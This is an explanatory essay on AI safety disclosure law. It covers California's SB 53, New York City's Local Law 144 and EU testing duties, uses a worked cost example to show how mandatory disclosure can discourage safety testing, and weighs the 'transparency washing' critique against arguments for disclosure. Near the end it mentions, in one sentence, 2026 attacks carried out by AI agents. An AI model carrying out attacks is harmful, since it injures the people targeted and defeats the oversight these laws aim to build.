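A duty to report whatever a company finds can make it look less hard. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $20 million to fix. If the company leaves the danger alone, there is a 5% chance of an accident that costs it $1 billion. The test is worthwhile for the company:

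Expected saving: 10% × 5% × $1 billion = $5 million

Expected cost: $2 million + 10% × $20 million = $4 million.

Now suppose the law makes the company publish any danger it finds, at a cost of $80 million in lost sales and lawsuits. The expected cost of testing rises to

$2 million + 10% × ($20 million + $80 million) = $12 million,

and the company is better off not knowing. If the accident would also cost other people $9 billion, the test would have prevented $50 million of expected harm in total.

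These numbers are invented, but employers in New York City face a similar choice. Wright and colleagues put the most an employer could owe for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Companies in industries with far stricter rules face the same temptation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while companies formally complied with the rules.

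The obvious remedy is a duty to test, which the EU imposes on developers of the most capable models and SB 53 does not. In the example, the duty would work only if skipping the test cost the company more than $7 million on average, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small. Confidential reporting would also help by making it less costly to report a danger. If that cost fell below $10 million, the company would choose to test.

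A company could still meet a duty to test by running a weak test. Only seven of the 12 frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to run evaluations designed to bring out everything a model can do. Legislators would therefore have to require companies to make a serious attempt at this, or let an outside evaluator do it.

### Whether disclosure takes the place of rules

Some critics of corporate power think better disclosure forms would not address the underlying problem. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power to change it, and that it can even make people cynical when misconduct continues after everyone knows about it. They also objected that transparency leaves individuals to find, understand and act on information.

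This criticism closely fits Local Law 144. The law sets no limit on how biased hiring software may be, so an employer could publish an audit showing severe bias and keep using the software. An applicant who reads the audit can apply anyway or not apply, because the employer generally doesn't have to offer another kind of assessment. The law gives applicants no right to sue and no information about how biased the human alternative would be.

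People exposed to catastrophic risks have even less choice than job seekers, who can at least avoid a particular employer. Nobody can avoid a pandemic by reading a developer's framework. If disclosure is the only rule, the company still decides how much danger everyone else must accept.

Disclosure can also make the company look responsible. Monika Zalnieriute, a legal scholar, called this "transparency washing" in 2021 and argued that it distracts from the concentration of power in technology companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar argument about audits in 2023. A developer with a published framework and a favourable audit can tell legislators that it is already accountable, even if neither document made it change a decision.

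Supporters of disclosure reply that published promises give critics something to enforce. The Midas Project's complaint and California's suit against OpenAI both draw on the company's public statements. Published practices may also influence ordinary negligence cases. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A victim's lawyer could similarly point to a safety test that one developer had published and ask why another had not run it.

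Supporters also see disclosure as a source of evidence for stricter rules. Wan and colleagues say that the first transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's disclosure rules. Even Local Law 144 created a record that researchers and state auditors could use to expose the law's failures. The city has since promised more active enforcement, according to AI Audits USA, but only after more than two years of weak results.

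California's experience gives each side some support. SB 53 followed the veto of a stricter bill, so it did not displace a rule already in force. Illinois then added compulsory audits, and California is considering much stronger controls. But the 2026 attacks by AI agents did far more than any company's filing to put those controls on the agenda. Legislators who intend disclosure as a first step could commit to the next step by setting a date for it, as the pending New York bill on minimum standards for frameworks would do.
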